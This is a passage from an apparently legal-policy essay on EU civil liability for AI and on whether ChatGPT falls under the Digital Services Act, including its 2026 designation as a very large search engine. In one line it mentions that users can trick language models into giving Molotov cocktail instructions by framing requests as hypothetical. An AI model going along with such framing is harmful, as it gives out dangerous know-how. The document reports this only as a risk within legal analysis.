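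In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, the Italian private law professor Andrea Bertolini rejects both the AILD and joint liability as a way of dealing with uncertainty about the cause. Bertolini thinks the AILD's presumption of causation would have come too late to help many victims. The claimant would first have had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage, which may be the hardest part of the case.

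Bertolini gives the example of a car with a self-driving function that leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked vehicle. The system may have failed, or the driver may have switched it off or ignored a warning to take over. The owner of the parked vehicle might have to find out which of these happened before using the presumption. A court could avoid this by treating the whole car as the AI system, but then the rule would come close to strict liability. He expected claimants to rely on other national rules instead.

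He therefore ranks keeping the AILD unchanged below withdrawing it, because the unchanged directive would have left the law fragmented and obstructed a better reform. He would prefer an amended directive with a clear fault-based rule for high-risk AI systems, the option closest to Botero Arcila's baseline. But his first choice is strict liability for those systems. A single "operator", the business that controls the system and profits from it, would pay the victim even if it had been careful, except in cases of force majeure (such as a natural disaster) and perhaps where the victim had been totally reckless. The operator could then sue other companies in the chain.

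Bertolini argues for a single defendant by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. If two hunters fire carelessly and one bullet hits a third, both did something wrong, and many courts would make both liable even if nobody knows whose bullet it was. In AI accidents, it is often less clear who did something wrong. If a man with a bionic arm drives off the road, he may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or someone may have maintained it badly. Bertolini compares this to not knowing whether a person was shot, attacked by a wolf or hit by a falling branch. If the law made every company pay simply for being involved, each would have to insure itself against accidents it could not prevent.

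Under Botero Arcila's baseline, the victim would have to work out which companies were at fault, although shifting the burden of proof would help. Under Bertolini's approach, a single operator would be liable, so the victim would know whom to sue. In the hiring example, this could be the employer. The vendor would then have a reason to retrain the model only if the employer could make the vendor reimburse the compensation it paid, and their contract might rule this out.

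Zenner warns that a startup adapting an AI model may have to accept contract terms that make it liable for any harm the adapted model causes. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, also warns that powerful developers could force customers to give up their right to recover damages. It recommends joint liability that reaches model developers and component suppliers. Bertolini wants the law to give the operator an express right to sue others in the chain, but this right would be worth little if developers could remove it by contract.

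He also disagrees with Botero Arcila about what liability can achieve. He finds no evidence that product liability has made companies invest more in safety, and credits safety regulation and reputation instead. If he is right, her argument about incentives is much weaker, and the main reason for liability is to compensate victims. But he says that few people sued under the old PLD and even fewer won. A law that seldom made companies pay was unlikely to change their behaviour, so its record is weak evidence about a law that victims could use more easily.

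Kyle Logue, an American law professor, likewise favours no-fault liability. Under his version, enterprise liability, a business pays for the harm its activities cause, however careful it was. Unlike Botero Arcila's baseline, this would compensate the applicants who would have been wrongly rejected even if the company had taken every worthwhile precaution. It would also give the company a reason to look for precautions that courts would not have thought to require. The civil society groups that signed the CDT letter wanted any replacement for the AILD to include no-fault liability, so Botero Arcila's baseline is more cautious than what they asked for.

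Her caution makes sense for hiring and credit, where, as Hacker noted, even a working system harms the people it rejects. A court needs a standard for how the tool should have treated applicants to decide which rejections were wrongful. Strict liability would spare an applicant from proving that the company was careless, but the applicant would still need evidence of how the tool assessed them.

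## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act: her 2023 essay and the 2026 designation

Chatbots can harm people through what they write, as hiring tools do through their decisions. Suppose a landlord asks ChatGPT about a prospective tenant. It falsely answers that she has a fraud conviction, and he rents the flat to someone else. Neither the revised PLD nor the AI Act would entitle her to damages.

Botero Arcila took up this kind of harm in August 2023, a month before her draft on AI liability, in *Is it a Platform?*, an essay for the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. She asked how EU liability rules apply to harmful speech and false information from large language models (Botero Arcila, 2023). She answered that many of the risks "can and should be addressed, at the outset, with current content moderation law" (quoted from the Berkman Klein Center's short 2023 notice of the essay, also titled *Is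 it a Platform?*). In the EU, that law is mainly the Digital Services Act (DSA).

### Protection and duties under the DSA

The DSA regulates intermediary services, which transmit or store information that other people supply. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, only transmits it. A caching service keeps temporary copies to make transmission faster. A hosting service, such as a cloud storage company, stores information at a user's request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public at the user's request.

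All of these services have some protection from liability for their users' content. If someone posts a false accusation on a social network, the network does not owe damages if it was unaware of the illegal post and removes it promptly after learning of it. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that intermediaries historically received this protection because they have no editorial control over what their users write. A newspaper has editorial control, so it does not get this protection. The DSA leaves it to other laws, mostly national ones, to determine whether the accusation is illegal and how much the victim can claim.

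Hosting services must also run a "notice-and-action" system that lets anyone report content they believe is illegal. Once a company receives a sufficiently clear report, it is treated as knowing about the content and can lose its protection from liability if it does nothing.

Very large services have further duties, which are a form of risk regulation. Once a platform or search engine reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU, the European Commission can designate it as "very large". The company must then assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society, and pay for independent audits.

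The DSA combines duties to prevent harm with limits on liability, while Botero Arcila's work on AI generally calls for more effective liability. The DSA does let users seek compensation if a company harms them by breaching its duties under the Act (Article 54), but the prospective tenant was not the one using ChatGPT.

### Why she looked to the law on search engines

Botero Arcila starts with the risks of language models, which confidently present invented information as fact. Users can trick them into explaining how to build a Molotov cocktail by asking hypothetical questions. The models may make disinformation cheaper to produce, although she notes that some people think this risk is overblown because disinformation was already cheap. They can also imitate a personal conversation, which makes them persuasive and useful for fraud.

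Some of her other concerns, such as bias and opacity, apply to AI systems in general. But the risks to public debate resemble those of social media, and ChatGPT already had an estimated 100 million users in January 2023. She reasons that if the harm is similar, lawmakers can start with existing rules for online information.

For those rules to apply, ChatGPT has to fit one of the DSA's categories. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format". According to Bassini and Palumbo, Botero Arcila emphasised that the definition does not depend on the format. Information about a prospective tenant, for example, can be presented as a list of links or as a paragraph written by a language model.

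The requirement to search "in principle, all websites" was a greater obstacle in 2023, because ChatGPT without web access could answer only from what it had learned in training. A version with web access was about to launch, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine also argued in 2023 for treating ChatGPT as a search engine. When the Commission designated the first very large services in April 2023, one of its officials said that future AI legislation was more likely to cover systems like ChatGPT. The official told the news service Agence Europe that the DSA would matter if a company linked such a system to a service like Google, Bing or YouTube.

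Even if ChatGPT is a search engine, it is unclear whether OpenAI has any protection from liability. The DSA classifies search engines as intermediary services but does not specify whether they are conduits, caches or hosts. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) quotes Botero Arcila's view that search engines "don't fit squarely in the definition of any of the intermediaries". She adds that they "could fit into the broader definition of a hosting service" that the EU's Court of Justice used in a case about Google. ChatGPT stores users' queries on its servers, much as Google's advertising service, AdWords, stores what advertisers enter.

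On this reading, OpenAI could claim a host's protection for at least some content. She is right to say only "could", because the DSA contains no protection specifically for search engines. The Council, which represents the member states, had wanted to give them the same protection as caching services, but the final law does not include this. The intellectual property blog IPKat (2022) concluded that some functions of ordinary search engines arguably count as caching and others as hosting, so a court would have to examine each function separately.

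### The objection that the model writes the answer

The main objection is that ChatGPT does not pass on other people's content. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argue that users request information through their prompts but can hardly be said to provide it, since the model produces the text. They cite a 2011 eBay judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a host can lose its protection if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company whose model writes the text is more involved than one that only promotes what a seller has written.

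This argument would help the prospective tenant, because a court would treat OpenAI more like a newspaper than a social network. But if ChatGPT is not an intermediary service, OpenAI also escapes the DSA's risk duties.

Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers are not hosted content, but point out that ChatGPT stores users' prompts so that they can return to earlier conversations. Paying users can also build a "custom GPT", a version of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish it for other users to find. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore consider ChatGPT a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. They would apply the search engine rules even when it answers without searching the web, because a model trained on much of the internet serves the same purpose as an index of websites.

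Their point about custom GPTs is convincing, since publishing one is much like posting on a platform. If a user writes the false accusation into a custom GPT's instructions, OpenAI is hosting that user's content. But the landlord only typed a question, and the model made up the conviction. Storing his question does not mean he supplied the answer, so the hybrid classification gives OpenAI little reason to expect protection for the answer.

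The comparison with an index is weaker because people usually can't trace a model's answer to a particular source, whereas a search engine can show which page a statement came from. The DSA also counts people as users of a search engine if they see information that it has indexed and presented. This definition fits ChatGPT when it searches the web, but only a generous interpretation would cover ChatGPT when it does not.

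Bassini and Palumbo concede that chatbots fit the DSA badly but would apply it anyway, or create a special regime based on it. They propose that AI companies accept the DSA's risk duties and in return receive the protection from liability that hosts have. They cite Botero Arcila's essay, among others, in support of this approach.

They argue that the AI Act's risk duties for general-purpose models are not enough, because those duties concern the model before a company builds it into a product. If a chatbot might encourage self-harm, its developer can test the model and train it to respond safely. But the app that people use also needs safeguards, such as showing a warning, interrupting the conversation or contacting emergency services. The DSA could require these. They also say it would be odd for the DSA to cover Grok because it is built into the social network X, but not an equally risky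 chatbot with its own website.

Bassini and Palumbo are less persuasive on the other half of the trade. They want to spare companies strict liability for text from a "black box". But a court could instead apply fault-based liability, which would make OpenAI pay only if it had been careless. Under their proposal, the prospective tenant would receive nothing from OpenAI for the flat she lost before anyone reported the false answer.

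Reporting it might not help much either. A social network can delete a post, but ChatGPT generates each answer anew, so it could still give the next landlord the same answer after the first landlord's conversation was deleted. OpenAI would have to filter answers about her or change the model, and the DSA's hosting rules were not written for this.

The trade is also hard to reconcile with Botero Arcila's later argument that risk regulation needs liability law alongside it. The two are compatible only to the extent that the protection is conditional. A company that ignored a clear report could still have to pay, so it would have a reason to act on reports but less reason to prevent the first false answer.

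### The Commission's decision

The question became pressing in October 2025, when OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU. A Commission spokesman said that large language models could fall under the DSA but that this required "case-by-case" analysis, according to GDN Online. Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could direct people to a website. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

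On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE), the first AI chatbot so designated, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The only other VLOSEs were Google Search and Bing. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then declared 159.1 million monthly users, more than Bing's 119 million but far fewer than Google's 364 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since given a higher figure, 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

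The European Commission explained in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses in areas including illegal content, minors, mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights and elections. It must also undergo independent audits every year. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, and OpenAI must publish a database of them. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

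The European Commission gave OpenAI four months from notification, or until "January 2027", to comply with these additional duties. But MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) put the deadline at the end of November, and PPC Land put it at the end of December.

Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, but the Commission may take years to impose one. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026, two years after designating it.

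It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. OpenAI counts only users of the search feature, and The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the designation covers only the parts that retrieve information. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. Snapchat's designation is a precedent for a narrow reading, since it covers the social network but not the messaging service.

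But the DSA also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and the Commission has claimed the power to investigate them. If a teenager talks to ChatGPT about self-harm and ChatGPT never searches the web, OpenAI may still have to consider that risk because the same model writes the search answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for this interpretation. Making the model safer for one function would be difficult without examining how it behaves in the other.

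The Commission chose the category Botero Arcila had pointed to three years earlier, and it did not require a list of links. But its decision is narrower than her argument because it relied on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. The Commission did not say whether a language model without that ability would also be a search engine.

The Commission's announcement also did not mention protection from liability. The Next Web argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield. That designation would have strengthened OpenAI's claim to be a host, but the company would still have had to show that a user had supplied the illegal content. OpenAI already offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, the DSA's rule for hosting services. The form does not settle whether OpenAI is a host, because the company may be one for custom GPTs but not for the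 model's answers.

If the prospective tenant sued OpenAI, a national court would have to decide whether the company was a host for the sentence about her, and could ask the Court of Justice for guidance. If OpenAI was not a host, she would still have to meet the requirements of national law. The new duties might help her, because designated companies have to publish reports on their risk assessments and audits. If OpenAI had identified false accusations as a serious risk but done little about them, she could use its report as evidence of carelessness.
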